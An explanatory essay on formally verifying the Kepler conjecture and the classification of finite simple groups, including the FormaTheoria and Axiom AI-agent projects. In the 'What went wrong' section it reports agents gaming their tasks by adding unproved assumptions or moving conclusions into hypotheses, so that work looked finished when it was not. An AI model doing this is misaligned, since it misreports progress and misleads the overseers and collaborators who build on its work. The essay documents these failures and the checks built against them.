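The team had to prove that its list of possible counterexamples, the tame graphs, was complete. Bauer and Nipkow had a first version of this proof by 2006, and it was the project's first major success.

Flyspeck researchers first rewrote Hales's Java search program as definitions in Isabelle's logic, so that they could prove theorems about it. They then gave a long proof that the search finds every tame graph. Finally, they had Isabelle run the search and confirm that every graph it found was on Hales's list.

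The search is faster with clever rules for abandoning partial graphs that cannot lead to a tame graph, but such rules are hard to justify in a formal proof. Bauer and Nipkow looked for a compromise between these rules and cruder ones, which are slower but easier to justify. Their search may keep some graphs that are not tame, but this is harmless because the linear programs rule them out later.

When Hales rebuilt the proof around Marchal's idea, the definition of tame changed. The list of tame graphs grew from 2,771 to 18,762, and the number of graphs the search had to examine rose from about 20 million to 2 billion. Nipkow had to make the search more efficient before it would run in a few hours again.

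Even then, running every step of a search this large through Isabelle's kernel would have been far too slow. Isabelle instead translated the definitions into an ordinary program, ran it, and accepted the answer as a theorem. This part of the proof therefore depends on the translation and the software that ran the program, as well as the kernel.

### Certificates for the linear programs

For each tame graph, the team had to show that a system of linear constraints has no solution. Finding the reason can take a lot of computation, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition. Hales and colleagues illustrate this with a small system:

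x − √2 y ≤ π, x + y ≤ √35, x ≥ 5, y ≥ 0.

The first step is to get rid of the irrational numbers by rounding them in the direction that loosens the constraints. This gives

x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15 and x + y ≤ 6.

If we multiply the second of these by 1.42 and add it to the first, y cancels and we get 2.42x ≤ 11.67. But x is at least 5, so 2.42x is at least 12.1, a contradiction. The looser system therefore has no solution, and neither does the original. The multipliers 1, 1.42 and 2.42 form a *certificate*. Anyone who has them can check the contradiction without knowing how to solve linear programs.

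Solovyev used a standard optimization package to search for the multipliers. The package works with rounded numbers, so the unknowns may not cancel exactly, and a second program adjusted the multipliers until the unknowns canceled. HOL Light then did the arithmetic with whole numbers. The proof does not depend on either program being correct, because HOL Light would reject a wrong certificate.

For about half of the graphs, the linear constraints were too loose at first and had a solution. The software then split the problem in two, for instance by treating distances above and below some value separately, and kept splitting until every case had a certificate. HOL Light also had to prove that each system of constraints followed from the geometry, since a certificate for the wrong system would be useless.

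### Proving inequalities in the cloud

Proving the nonlinear inequalities was the largest computation. Each inequality has at most six variables, and most require that at every point of a box-shaped region, at least one of several functions is negative. Solovyev proved them with interval arithmetic, as Hales and Ferguson had in 1998, but this time every calculation had to be carried out as a formal proof.

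For example, suppose we want to prove that x² − x + 1 is positive for every x between 0 and 1. Over the whole range, x² lies in [0, 1] and −x lies in [−1, 0], so the expression lies in

[0, 1] + [−1, 0] + 1 = [0, 2].

This does not rule out 0. The interval is too wide because the calculation treats x² and x as if they could vary separately, with x² equal to 0 while x is 1. If we cut the range in half, we get

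- for x in [0, 0.5]: [0, 0.25] + [−0.5, 0] + 1 = [0.5, 1.25];
- for x in [0.5, 1]: [0.25, 1] + [−1, −0.5] + 1 = [0.25, 1.5].

Both intervals contain only positive numbers, which proves the inequality.

To keep down the number of boxes, Solovyev's method also uses the slope of the function. At the midpoint, x = 0.5, our expression equals 0.75 and its slope is 0. Its second derivative is 2 everywhere. By Taylor's theorem, the expression at a distance of at most 0.5 from the midpoint differs from 0.75 by at most

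0 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25.

It therefore lies in [0.5, 1] over the whole range, and no cut is necessary. The slope can also remove a variable from the problem, because a function that always increases in one direction has its maximum on one face of the box.

HOL Light's kernel cannot check arithmetic done in a computer's hardware, so Solovyev had to prove every addition and multiplication as a small theorem, which is slower by orders of magnitude. He sped this up by storing large addition and multiplication tables as theorems and by using no more digits than each calculation needed. An ordinary program first worked out where to cut each box, and HOL Light then proved the inequality on the resulting pieces.

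Hales had meanwhile spent months adjusting the inequalities until an ordinary program could verify all of them in about 10 hours. The formal version took about 5,000 processor-hours, roughly 500 times as long, although the machines may not be comparable. The team ran it on Microsoft's Azure cloud in July and August 2014, mostly on 32 processor cores at a time, so it took less than a week of running time. That October, a second run at Radboud University in the Netherlands took about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results.

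### Joining the pieces

No single run of a proof assistant has ever produced the whole proof. The Flyspeck project's announcement of 10 August 2014 gives the final HOL Light theorem, which in words is:

*if* the list of tame graphs is complete *and* the nonlinear inequalities hold, *then* the Kepler conjecture is true.

This theorem covers the text and the linear programs. The team still had to connect it to the two results it assumes.

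The team proved the inequalities in about 600 separate sessions of HOL Light. To protect its kernel, HOL Light does not let one session import a theorem from another without repeating the proof. The team wrote a modified version that allows this, with a safeguard. After proving a theorem, a session writes out the theorem and every definition and axiom behind it as one long text, and saves a short fingerprint of that text. Another session may use the theorem only if its own version has the same fingerprint. If the two sessions had defined distance differently, for example, the fingerprints would not match. The team used the modified version only to assemble the inequalities and to check that none was missing.

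The safeguard works better against accidents than against fraud, since someone with access to the files could save a fingerprint for a theorem that nobody had proved.

To use the tame-graph theorem, proved in Isabelle, in HOL Light, Hales and colleagues translated its statement and all the definitions it depends on by hand. They then assumed the translated statement in HOL Light without proving it there. They have a good argument that a correct translation is enough. The graphs have at most 15 nodes, so the theorem could in principle be written as a very large but finite formula of true-or-false conditions, and two consistent systems cannot give opposite results for such a formula. The translation could still contain a mistake, though both systems at least take their list of graphs from the same file.

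The two systems also use different definitions of a plane graph, which is a graph drawn without crossings. In Isabelle, it is any graph that one of Hales's algorithms from about 1993 can produce. The HOL Light definition instead uses Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of nodes, edges and regions. Hales had to prove in HOL Light how the two definitions are related, and found it "a very unpleasant experience", because he had written the algorithm without ever thinking of verifying it. Because of this work, nobody has to take it on trust that the algorithm produces every graph the proof needs.

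### Auditing the result

Someone who doubts the result no longer has to follow the geometry, but does have to trust HOL Light and Isabelle, the modified HOL Light, and the hand translation. HOL Light's kernel is the best studied of these. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison (2006) verified a detailed but imperfect model of the kernel that left out the part that handles definitions. Other researchers later covered definitions.

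Even with a correct kernel, a proof script can make HOL Light accept a false formula. The scripts are ordinary programs in the language OCaml, which has a little-known function that can get round the kernel's protection. Adams demonstrated this with a puzzle, a short extract from a real Flyspeck script that he had altered so that HOL Light accepted a formula with a fourth power where a square belongs. The trick relied on a harmless-looking utility that was already part of the project. He reported no sign that any contributor had cheated, but he pointed out that a project which pays outsiders should not rely on their honesty.

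The README for the Flyspeck project's *text_formalization* directory points outsiders to a file that summarizes the formal results in the official account, and to a cautious version of the build script that reports errors in more detail. Hales and colleagues ask an auditor to do the following:

- run the scripts and confirm that they produce the final theorem;
- read the definitions behind the theorem and confirm that they have their usual meaning;
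- make sure that nobody has added axioms;
- examine the proof assistants for flaws or tricks, including in how they display formulas;
- compare the Isabelle theorem with its HOL Light translation, and the two lists of graphs with each other;
- inspect the modified HOL Light.

Running the main script takes about five hours on an ordinary computer. Only a small part of the audit, such as reading the definitions, requires a mathematician. To make this easier, Hales and colleagues proved facts that uniquely identify what is being defined. For π, they proved that for every n, π/4 differs from the sum 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … ± 1/(2n + 1) by at most 1/(2n + 3), which is true of no other number.

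Adams carried out part of such an audit. He recorded every logical step in the formal proof of the text and replayed the steps in HOL Zero, a small proof assistant he had designed to be easy to trust. The replay contains only logical steps, so it would not carry over a trick hidden in a script. It took about six hours, revealed no added axioms and produced the same theorem. This is strong evidence for the text, but the replayed theorem assumes the results of all three computations. Adams also acknowledged that he was not an independent auditor, because he had worked on Flyspeck.

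Hales reports that at least three parties have rechecked every part of the proof: the team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. Urban co-authored the official account, so only the referee was clearly an outsider. Rerunning the scripts would expose a missing file or a faulty processor, but not a false statement in the hand translation, because every rerun uses the same translation.

Adams wrote in 2016 that none of the large formalizations had yet received a comprehensive independent audit. For Flyspeck, he thought someone would first have to redo the tame-graph proof so that another system could replay it. Importing the 600 sessions of inequalities into one session might then take a month. In 2018 Harrison, Solovyev and Freek Wiedijk took some steps toward moving the graph search into HOL Light, and Solovyev's experiments suggested it would need about 3,000 hours of computing. Hales wrote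 in 2022 that the move was still unfinished, and called the hand translation the "weakest link" in the project.

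## How did AI agents formalize the classification?

While Hales's team was still working on Flyspeck, another team formalized the first large piece of the classification. In September 2012 Georges Gonthier and his collaborators announced that they had checked a proof of the odd-order theorem in Coq, now called Rocq. The work took 15 people six years, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), an article from a Chinese science newspaper. The team worked from two later books that set out the argument more systematically than Feit and Thompson's 255-page paper. The formal proof is about 40,000 lines long and relies on an algebra library that the team wrote largely for this purpose.

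The classification is about 59 times as long as Feit and Thompson's paper, so at the same pace the same team would have needed about 350 years. Later parts could have reused the library, but the job would still have been far larger than any formalization people had attempted. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a Lean user called it "hopeless" to try to get humans to formalize the proof, and suggested making it a standard challenge for AI. The user thought AI might soon do a decent job because the classification relies on fairly elementary arguments, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem needs a lot of advanced machinery.

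### Four theorems in seven months

A team from Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick took up the challenge in 2026 with FormaTheoria, a workflow in which AI agents turn mathematical literature into Lean. Between 22 January and 2 August, it produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean and proofs of four theorems:

- the odd-order theorem;
- Glauberman's Z* theorem, which implies that every involution in a nonabelian finite simple group commutes with at least one other conjugate of itself;
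- the Brauer–Suzuki theorem, which rules out simple groups whose largest subgroups of order a power of 2 are of a certain kind with only one involution;
- the Bender–Suzuki theorem, which lists the simple groups with a strongly embedded subgroup (the case p = 2 of the strongly p-embedded subgroups described earlier).

The workflow starts from a theorem in a book or paper and proceeds as follows:

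1. One agent finds the text and another transcribes it.
2. A translating agent writes the theorem's statement in Lean and leaves the proof blank.
3. A reviewing agent compares the Lean statement with the source, without seeing the translating agent's reasoning or any earlier review. If it finds a discrepancy, the translating agent tries again.
4. A proving agent tries to fill in the proof. If the theorem is too hard, another agent splits it into smaller lemmas.
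5. Whenever an agent needs a published result that is not yet in Lean, the workflow first runs all these steps on that result.
6. If two results don't fit together, a reconciling agent compares their sources and attempts a repair, while all other work stops.

When the agents cannot solve a problem, they refer it to a person.

A proving agent could make its task easier by changing the theorem. To prevent this, the software takes a fingerprint of every existing statement before the agent begins and rejects the agent's work if any statement has changed. Only the reconciling agent may alter a statement that has already passed review.

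Lean cannot check whether a statement has the same meaning as its source, so the reviewing agent has to check this. The Tsinghua team tested this step on ten randomly chosen items, and people judged the translations. Without a review, six were correct. When the reviewing agent could only accept or reject a translation, seven were correct, and when it also explained what was wrong, nine were. All ten were correct after another agent updated the reviewer's checklist based on earlier failures. Ten items are too few to measure an error rate, but reviews clearly mattered in the main project too. In the first part of one of the two books on the odd-order theorem, the reviewing agent sent back 11 of the 14 sections at least once.

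### How the work grew and where it got stuck

Flyspeck's contributors had a blueprint, but the Tsinghua agents had to discover much of their task as they went. They used 357 pages from three books that people gave them, and another 680 pages from twelve books and papers that they found by following references. This is some evidence that a newcomer can trace the classification's literature from print. The original proof would have been a harder test, though, because 11 of the agents' 15 sources were books, which are usually better organized than research papers.

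The proof of the Bender–Suzuki theorem uses 30,298 theorems and definitions from the project, with 186,187 direct dependencies between them. For at least half of these items, the longest chain of earlier results has no more than two steps, but the longest chain leading to the final theorem has 458. *FormaTheoria* describes a stretch of 19 consecutive levels with only one item each. The agents probably had to prove those items almost one after another, however many agents were available.

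Working in parallel still saved a lot of time. In an experiment on Glauberman's theorem, a run took 51.4 hours with one proving agent at a time and 12.3 hours with up to ten at once, which was 4.2 times faster. The parallel run used 46 percent more tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Its longest single task took 7.6 hours, so more agents could not have shortened the run below that unless someone split the task.

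The agents had the most trouble connecting parts of the proof. Agents that reconciled the parts changed 284 of the 10,417 theorems and definitions in the parts where the team counted such changes. About two thirds of the changes were in two sections of one book, the two that relied most on results from other sections. Even if every section is correct, two of them may define the same thing differently, and someone then has to prove that the definitions agree.

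The odd-order theorem allows a fairly direct comparison with the human team, because both projects followed the same two books. The Lean proof takes up 626,021 lines, about 15 times as many as the Coq proof. Some of the difference comes from the languages and libraries, since Gonthier's team used a style designed for short proofs. The agents also wrote many small helper lemmas that a person might have combined. The Tsinghua team warns that its code is not yet a concise, reusable library. (Another project, listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, finished a separate proof of the odd-order theorem on 15 July 2026, and its developers call it the first in Lean.)

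### Axiom's 24 days

The Bender–Suzuki theorem is an early step in the classification. Most of its proof was still missing from Lean in August, and Axiom completed it in October.

On 1 October Axiom opened a channel for the project on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians drew up a blueprint with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. The first agents started the next day, claiming tasks through GitHub Issues, a tool for listing and assigning programming work. Some agents broke theorems into parts, some searched for existing results, and others wrote proofs, reviewed statements or combined code. An agent that needed an unproved result could ask another agent to prove it, and all the results went into one shared collection of code.

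A system called AxiomProver coordinated the agents. It used a changing mix of AI models, which Axiom has not named. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that dozens of agents worked at once, about as many as had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem the month before.

The agents built on Mathlib, Lean's main library, and on other projects, and took about 1.2 million lines from the Tsinghua team's code. Those lines make up less than 3 percent of the final total, but the Tsinghua code includes the odd-order and Bender–Suzuki theorems, which had taken seven months to reach. The 24-day figure therefore leaves out a substantial part of the work.

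By 10 October the agents had proved that the Monster exists and is simple. Axiom released the complete proof on 26 October. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, counts 2.05 million theorems, definitions and other declarations in the proof's 43.1 million lines. Mathlib had about 1.9 million lines in 2025, after eight years of work by a large community.

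Axiom's code has about 2,900 lines of Lean for each of the original 15,000 pages. The Tsinghua agents wrote about 2,500 lines per page for the two books on the odd-order theorem, while Gonthier's team wrote about 170. At the density of Gonthier's team, the whole classification would take about 2.6 million lines. The size of Axiom's code therefore probably depends as much on how agents write proofs as on the length of the classification.

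### What went wrong

The most detailed account of the project's difficulties is *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. It is secondhand, but the problems it describes are plausible, and the Tsinghua team had run into some of them too.

The first problem came soon after the start, when agents began adding assumptions to the statements they had to prove. Suppose the task is to prove that every nonabelian finite simple group contains an involution. An agent could assume that the group has even order, then finish in a few lines by pairing each element with its inverse. Lean would accept the proof because the new statement is true. But the added assumption is what the odd-order theorem proves, so the agent would have skipped almost all the work.

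An assumption like this cannot disappear on the way to the final theorem, because Lean rejects any argument that uses the result without first proving that the group has even order. But the task looks finished when it isn't, and other agents build on it. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on unproved assumptions, and then reorganize the work. The deleted lines were a tiny fraction of the final code, but the mistake would have taken far more work to fix if nobody had noticed it until later.

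One of the Tsinghua agents had made the same mistake by moving a theorem's conclusions into its assumptions, which made the proof trivial. The error came to light when another agent tried to use the theorem and found that it would first have to prove those same conclusions. The team's checklist for reviewing agents includes this mistake.

As the code grew, **checking fell behind**. When an agent changes a basic theorem, Lean may have to recheck everything that depends on it. The Tsinghua team needed more than half an hour to recheck its whole project. At that speed, checking Axiom's finished code once would take about 22 hours, and during the project dozens of agents were constantly adding code. Axiom's engineers ran checks in parallel and built a shared cache of earlier results for agents to reuse. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a more promotional account, says the engineers improvised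 as they rebuilt the project's infrastructure while the agents were running.

Progress stalled on 13 October, when dozens of agents were still producing code but completed only one of the project's 108 intermediate goals. They needed to average four or five a day to complete them all in 24 days.

The remaining tasks were too large. Each of the 380 tasks covered about 40 pages of the original proof on average, whereas Flyspeck had split a much shorter text into about 700 lemmas. A single task could contain many unsolved problems, so the agents could prove many lemmas without anyone knowing how much was left. Line counts didn't measure progress either, because the project averaged about 1.8 million lines a day whether or not they advanced the proof.

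Axiom split the hard proofs into smaller, more definite tasks. It also required agents to explain how the smaller results would combine to prove the original one. This matters because an agent can prove nine easy lemmas and leave all the difficulty in the tenth. The proof was complete less than two weeks later.

### What people did and what agents did

Axiom credits 31 people, including Letong Hong, the principal investigator. Twenty-six had engineering roles and eight had mathematical ones, with four people counted in both groups. People planned the work, dealt with the main obstacles, built the tools for checking and changed the plan when it failed. Agents wrote the formal proofs, did much of the searching, dividing and reviewing, and found errors in the published proofs. Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon about one serious error, and Solomon's work from 1976 suggested a way around it.

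| | Odd-order theorem in Coq | FormaTheoria | Axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | One theorem | Four theorems | The whole classification |
| Time | 6 years | About 7 months | 24 days |
| People | 15 | 7 authors | 31 contributors |
| Lines of proof | About 40,000 | More than 994,000 | About 43.1 million |
| Earlier formal work | A library written largely for the project | Mathlib | Mathlib, the Tsinghua code and other projects |

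If all 31 people had worked on all 24 days, their time would total about two years. The same calculation gives 90 years for Gonthier's team. Both figures are upper limits. The comparison favors Axiom because it omits the time people spent developing AxiomProver and the earlier libraries, but human labor per page still fell greatly.

The people at Axiom spent some of their time deciding what remained to be proved and how to divide the work, as Gorenstein had done in the 1970s. But Gorenstein had no mechanical way to check for missing cases, as the quasithin gap showed. Lean would not have accepted Axiom's final theorem without a proof of the quasithin case.

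## What errors did formal checking find in the published proofs?

Formalizing a published proof also reveals errors that its referees missed. Hales and his collaborators corrected about 45 passages in the published proof of the Kepler conjecture. Axiom's agents found many more slips in the classification's sources, along with 34 problems that the company considered noteworthy. Both theorems turned out to be true, but the referees of the Kepler proof had missed a gap in it, and one argument behind the classification had depended on a false claim for forty years.

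### The Kepler proof

*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* lists corrections to the 269-page version of 2006. Most fix misprints, such as "start" for "star" or a wrong subscript. One constant is ten times too large because of a missing zero. About a dozen corrections go beyond misprints and misplaced text. For example, the published version does not define a constant it uses, gives two conflicting definitions of one term, and omits a case from a list. One lemma combines two ways of dividing space that nobody had shown to be compatible. Another wrongly claims that a bound follows directly from an earlier theorem. The replacement argument relies on six computer calculations.

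The most serious problem concerned the regions into which Hales divided a sphere around the central ball. His main estimate applies only to regions bounded by a single polygon, but a region could in principle also contain a separate group of points, like an island in a lake. In that case, Hales slid the island around the sphere until it was close enough to the shore for a new arc to join them. This does not change the score, but it is allowed only if no two balls overlap along the way. The original proof omitted the case in which a ball on the island hits another ball hidden behind an existing arc, forcing the slide to stop too early.

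The 2009 article takes 13 pages to prove that this cannot happen. In one case, three arcs with a common endpoint separate the two colliding balls. The colliding balls are less than 1.4 radians apart, measured around the line from the central ball to that endpoint. But neighboring arcs are at least 0.7 radians apart, so the three arcs between the balls span at least 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 radians, a contradiction.

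Hales and his collaborators found this gap without a proof assistant while preparing the blueprint, when the formalization of the text had barely begun. The kernel of HOL Light would presumably have stopped at the same place, but writing the proof for a machine was enough to expose the problem.

The referees had given the graph search much less attention than the text. According to the article, they made only "a passing glance" at its more than 2,000 lines of Java. When Bauer and Nipkow checked the search formally, they found that the list of graphs was complete. The list had 5,128 entries, of which 2,357 were duplicates or graphs that were not tame, but these extra entries did no harm.

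The rest of the code was harder to review. Hales had written more than 50,000 lines and Ferguson another 137,000, many of them copied from one place to another. Hales's programs changed the processor's rounding direction at least 400 times, and each change affected every later calculation. A reader could not find some of the calculations that the proof cites. Sean McLaughlin rewrote most of this code, and the collaborators corrected some of the original programs and several misprinted inequalities.

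The list of corrections is probably incomplete, because the proof that Hales and colleagues formalized was not the one published in 2006.

### Errors in the classification's sources

Agents formalizing the classification worked from books and papers by many authors. *FormaTheoria* distinguishes five kinds of defect in such sources: misprints, missing conditions, ambiguous wording, incomplete arguments and false statements. A theorem printed without the words "of even order" may be false as stated, although an expert would supply them without noticing.

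When an agent cannot prove a statement, it is often hard to tell whether the source is wrong. Another agent may have copied or translated the statement incorrectly, the proof may need an earlier result that nobody has formalized yet, or the theorem may be too hard for the agent. A counterexample to a correctly translated statement shows that the source is wrong, and Axiom's agents found counterexamples in the two best-documented cases.

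Most of the problems Axiom reports were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing hypotheses. It separates these from 34 "noteworthy deviations from the published record" that it had to resolve. In news reports, 机器之心 includes misprints and missing conditions among the 34, while 虎嗅网 calls all 34 major logical errors and says the agents recorded hundreds of anomalies in all. Axiom's own description is the better guide. Going by it, the 34 seem to have been more than slips, but Axiom does not say that each one broke a proof.

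One error was in Aschbacher and Smith's volumes on quasithin groups. They claim in a lemma that two quantities are equal, but the agents found that this fails for SL₂(5), the group of two-by-two matrices with determinant 1 over the number system with five elements. One quantity is 1, but it would have to be 2 for the lemma to hold.

SL₂(5) is a natural place to look for such a counterexample. Its only involution is minus the identity, so its 2-rank is 1. Its quotient by the subgroup this involution generates is the alternating group on five letters, which has 2-rank 2. A mathematician who treats the two groups as interchangeable can easily confuse these ranks, though 机器之心 does not say which quantities the lemma compares.

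Replacing the equality with an inequality makes the lemma true but does not repair the proof. If a later step requires a number to be exactly 2, and the corrected lemma shows only that it is at most 2, the proof must also cover the case where it is 1. Axiom's team therefore had to extend an earlier argument to more groups and then rework the affected cases. A referee could have caught the false equality by testing the right small group, but would then have had to trace every later use of the lemma through 1,221 pages.

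### Walter's proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most substantial of the 34 problems was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The core of a group G, written O(G), is its largest normal subgroup of odd order. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines G as *unbalanced* if the centralizer of some involution in G has a core that is not contained in O(G).

A nonabelian simple group G has even order, so its core, O(G), is trivial. G is therefore unbalanced if any of its involutions has a centralizer with a nontrivial core. These cores obstruct Brauer's plan because the centralizers did not inherit this odd-order structure from the core of G. The theorem classifies these unbalanced groups.

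Two small groups show the difference. PSL₂(q) consists of the two-by-two matrices with determinant 1 over the number system with q elements, with each matrix counted as equal to its negative. Suppose that q is 7 or 11, and let t be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Its square is minus the identity, which counts as the identity, so t is an involution. Multiplying out shows that the elements that commute with t are of two kinds:

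- matrices with rows (a, b) and (−b, a), where a² + b² = 1;
- matrices with rows (a, b) and (b, −a), where a² + b² = −1.

For PSL₂(11), we calculate with remainders after division by 11. Each of the two equations has 12 solutions, giving 24 matrices. A matrix and its negative represent the same element, so the centralizer has order 12. It contains the matrix with rows (6, 3) and (−3, 6), whose cube is minus the identity. This matrix, its square and the identity form a normal subgroup of order 3. A subgroup of odd order can't be larger, because its order must divide 12. The centralizer therefore has a core of order 3, and PSL₂(11) is unbalanced.

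For PSL₂(7), each equation has 8 solutions, so the centralizer has order 16 ÷ 2 = 8. Its only subgroup of odd order is the trivial one. All the involutions in PSL₂(7) are conjugate, so the same is true of each one's centralizer, and PSL₂(7) is not unbalanced.

In both groups the order of the centralizer is q + 1. For q = 7 this is a power of 2, so it has no odd factor greater than 1. The same is true for every q above 3 that is a Mersenne prime, which is a prime one less than a power of 2, such as 7 or 31.

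Walter's proof assumes that an operation, applied to any simple group in a certain family, always produces a related simple group in the same family. Axiom's agents found that this fails for PSL₂(49), a group of order 58,800.

The number system with 49 elements contains the one with 7. Raising every element to its seventh power leaves those 7 elements unchanged and moves the other 42. Doing this twice raises each element to its 49th power, which equals the original element. Applying the operation to the entries of matrices gives a symmetry of PSL₂(49) of order two. Adding this symmetry to the group as a new involution doubles the group's order.

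The elements of PSL₂(49) that commute with the new involution form a group of order 336. PSL₂(7), of order 168, is a normal subgroup of this group. The quotient has order 2, so PSL₂(7) is the only nonabelian simple factor, and the operation leads from PSL₂(49) to PSL₂(7). But Walter's family excludes PSL₂(7). Huxiu (虎嗅网) attributes this to 7 being a Mersenne prime, which fits the calculation above. PSL₂(49) itself is unbalanced, since its involutions have centralizers of order 48 with a core of order 3.

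The mistake would have been easy to miss. A reader who tested the claim on PSL₂(121), for example, would have found no problem, because the same operation leads to PSL₂(11) and 11 is not a Mersenne prime. The next Mersenne prime after 7 is 31, so the next similar counterexample should be PSL₂(961), which has more than 400 million elements.

### The repair

The counterexample refutes a step in Walter's proof but not the theorem. Huxiu (虎嗅网) exaggerates when it writes that the whole 15,000-page proof was in danger of collapse. Axiom says it could have switched to the second-generation proof, but this would have required a great many results that the agents had not formalized.

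Instead, with advice from Lyons and Solomon, it took a new route based on Solomon's 1976 work on maximal 2-components. Roughly, a *2-component* is a subgroup that becomes a component once we divide out its core. From this idea, the agents formulated and proved a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops". The top of a 2-component is presumably the nonabelian simple group that remains after we divide out everything beneath it. For example, the top of SL₂(5) would be the alternating group on five letters.

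In the PSL₂(49) example, passing to a centralizer replaced one simple group with another. According to 机器之心, the new theorem gives conditions under which the relevant simple group stays the same across certain subgroups. It is Theorem 2.3 in Axiom's paper on the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Together with known results, it implies the form of the Unbalanced Group Theorem that the classification needs. Cureton and colleagues confirm that their formal proof uses this alternative route to avoid the problem in the published argument.

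After the formalization was complete, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route that uses first-generation methods and does not need the agents' new theorem. The shorter route supports Aschbacher's prediction that experts could repair errors without changing the main lines of the proof. The repair was quick compared with the quasithin case, partly because two mathematicians who had worked on the original proof were available to advise.

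### How often were the papers wrong?

If the 34 noteworthy problems came from all 15,000 pages of the original proof, there was one for every 441 pages, 2.3 times the rate of one per 1,000 pages assumed in the earlier calculation of expected errors. But nobody knows how many pages the agents effectively checked. Axiom's initial blueprint for the agents drew on 139 works, while the project page counts 715 papers and books. At about 30 pages each, the average for articles in the original proof, that would be roughly 4,200 or 21,500 pages.

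| What the 34 problems are compared with | Pages | Pages per problem |
|---|---|---|
| The whole original proof | 15,000 | 441 |
| 139 works in the initial blueprint, at 30 pages each | 4,170 | 123 |
| 715 papers and books, at 30 pages each | 21,450 | 631 |

None of these denominators is right. The 139 works include long books, so they probably total more than 4,170 pages. But the agents may have needed only one theorem from a long paper and left most of its pages unchecked. Some of the works may also lie outside the original 15,000 pages.

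The number of errors is uncertain too, because an agent that finds its own proof of a lemma may never discover that the published one is wrong. Lean would accept the new proof, and the error would go unlisted. The count of 34 also depends on what Axiom considered noteworthy. The Kepler proof had one correction for every 22 pages if we count the dozen or so more serious ones, but only one for every 135 pages if we count just the two that needed the longest new arguments. The Kepler list includes faults that Axiom might have classed as minor, so Hales and Ferguson were not necessarily more careless than the group theorists.

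None of the 34 errors was fatal to the classification. Like the earlier repairs, they are too few to show how rare fatal errors are, but they are evidence against a high rate. If 8 percent of errors were fatal, there would be only about a 6 percent chance of finding no fatal errors among 34.

Errors in published mathematics sometimes invalidate the result. According to 虎嗅网, Voevodsky discovered around 1999–2000 that a key lemma in his earlier work was false as stated. In 2013 he confirmed that another of his results, from 1989, was false, 15 years after someone had proposed a counterexample.

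## What can a formal check not settle?

Formal checking can expose errors in a proof, but the kernel cannot tell whether the theorem at the end is the one people wanted, and it may itself have bugs. In November 2026 the number theorist Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a theorem, especially if AI wrote the code. He set them out in a blog post, Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

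1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without an error?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three questions. The first requires a judgment about meaning.

### Is the statement faithful?

A formal statement is *faithful* if it means what mathematicians mean by the theorem. Buzzard gives an unfaithful version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because a statement can be well formed without being true. Adding the condition that a, b and c are positive fixes it.

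A mistake that makes a statement false should come to light when every attempt to prove the statement fails. A misstatement that is true is more dangerous. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, imagines a library in which "IsPrime" means a prime greater than 3. Lean would accept a proof that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who assumed that "IsPrime" had its usual meaning would wrongly conclude that this holds for all primes, including 2 and 3.

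Sometimes the formally checked theorem is not the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but anyone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think the proof of the conjecture had been formally checked.

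### The definitions behind the classification

Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only positive whole numbers, addition, powers and equality, so a reader can check its formal statement in a minute or two. The classification's statement needs a definition of every group on the list. Buzzard traced this statement to a file in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. The file draws on more than 250,000 lines, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that determine what the statement means. The proof has 43.1 million lines.

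At an assumed pace of one line a minute, a person could read the definitions in 93 hours, but the proof would take about 345 years of 40-hour weeks. Yet Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Reading them may not be enough either. For example, if a definition consists of a few large matrices that generate the group, even an expert cannot tell from the entries whether they generate the right one.

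Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct, and there is a good argument for this view. If a wrong entry in a definition replaced Janko's group of order 175,560 with some other group, the list would be missing a finite simple group. The formal theorem would then be false, and nobody could prove it. If the kernel is sound, the proof therefore rules out any mistake that leaves a finite simple group off the list.

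The proof gives no such protection against a list that is too long. The groups PSL₂(q) are all simple except PSL₂(2) and PSL₂(3), which have orders 6 and 12. If the definitions failed to exclude these two, every finite simple group would still be on the list, and the proof would still work. A Lean user made a related point in the Zulip Chat Archive about an earlier formal statement of the classification, which covered only the completeness of the list and not the other half of the theorem, that every group on the list is finite and simple.

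Two extra groups would do little harm, but it would be much worse to define one of the families so loosely that it included groups nobody had described. The theorem would then be true but would no longer be a classification. If the definitions had let in every simple group, agents would hardly have needed such a long proof, but a smaller loophole might not have shortened it noticeably.

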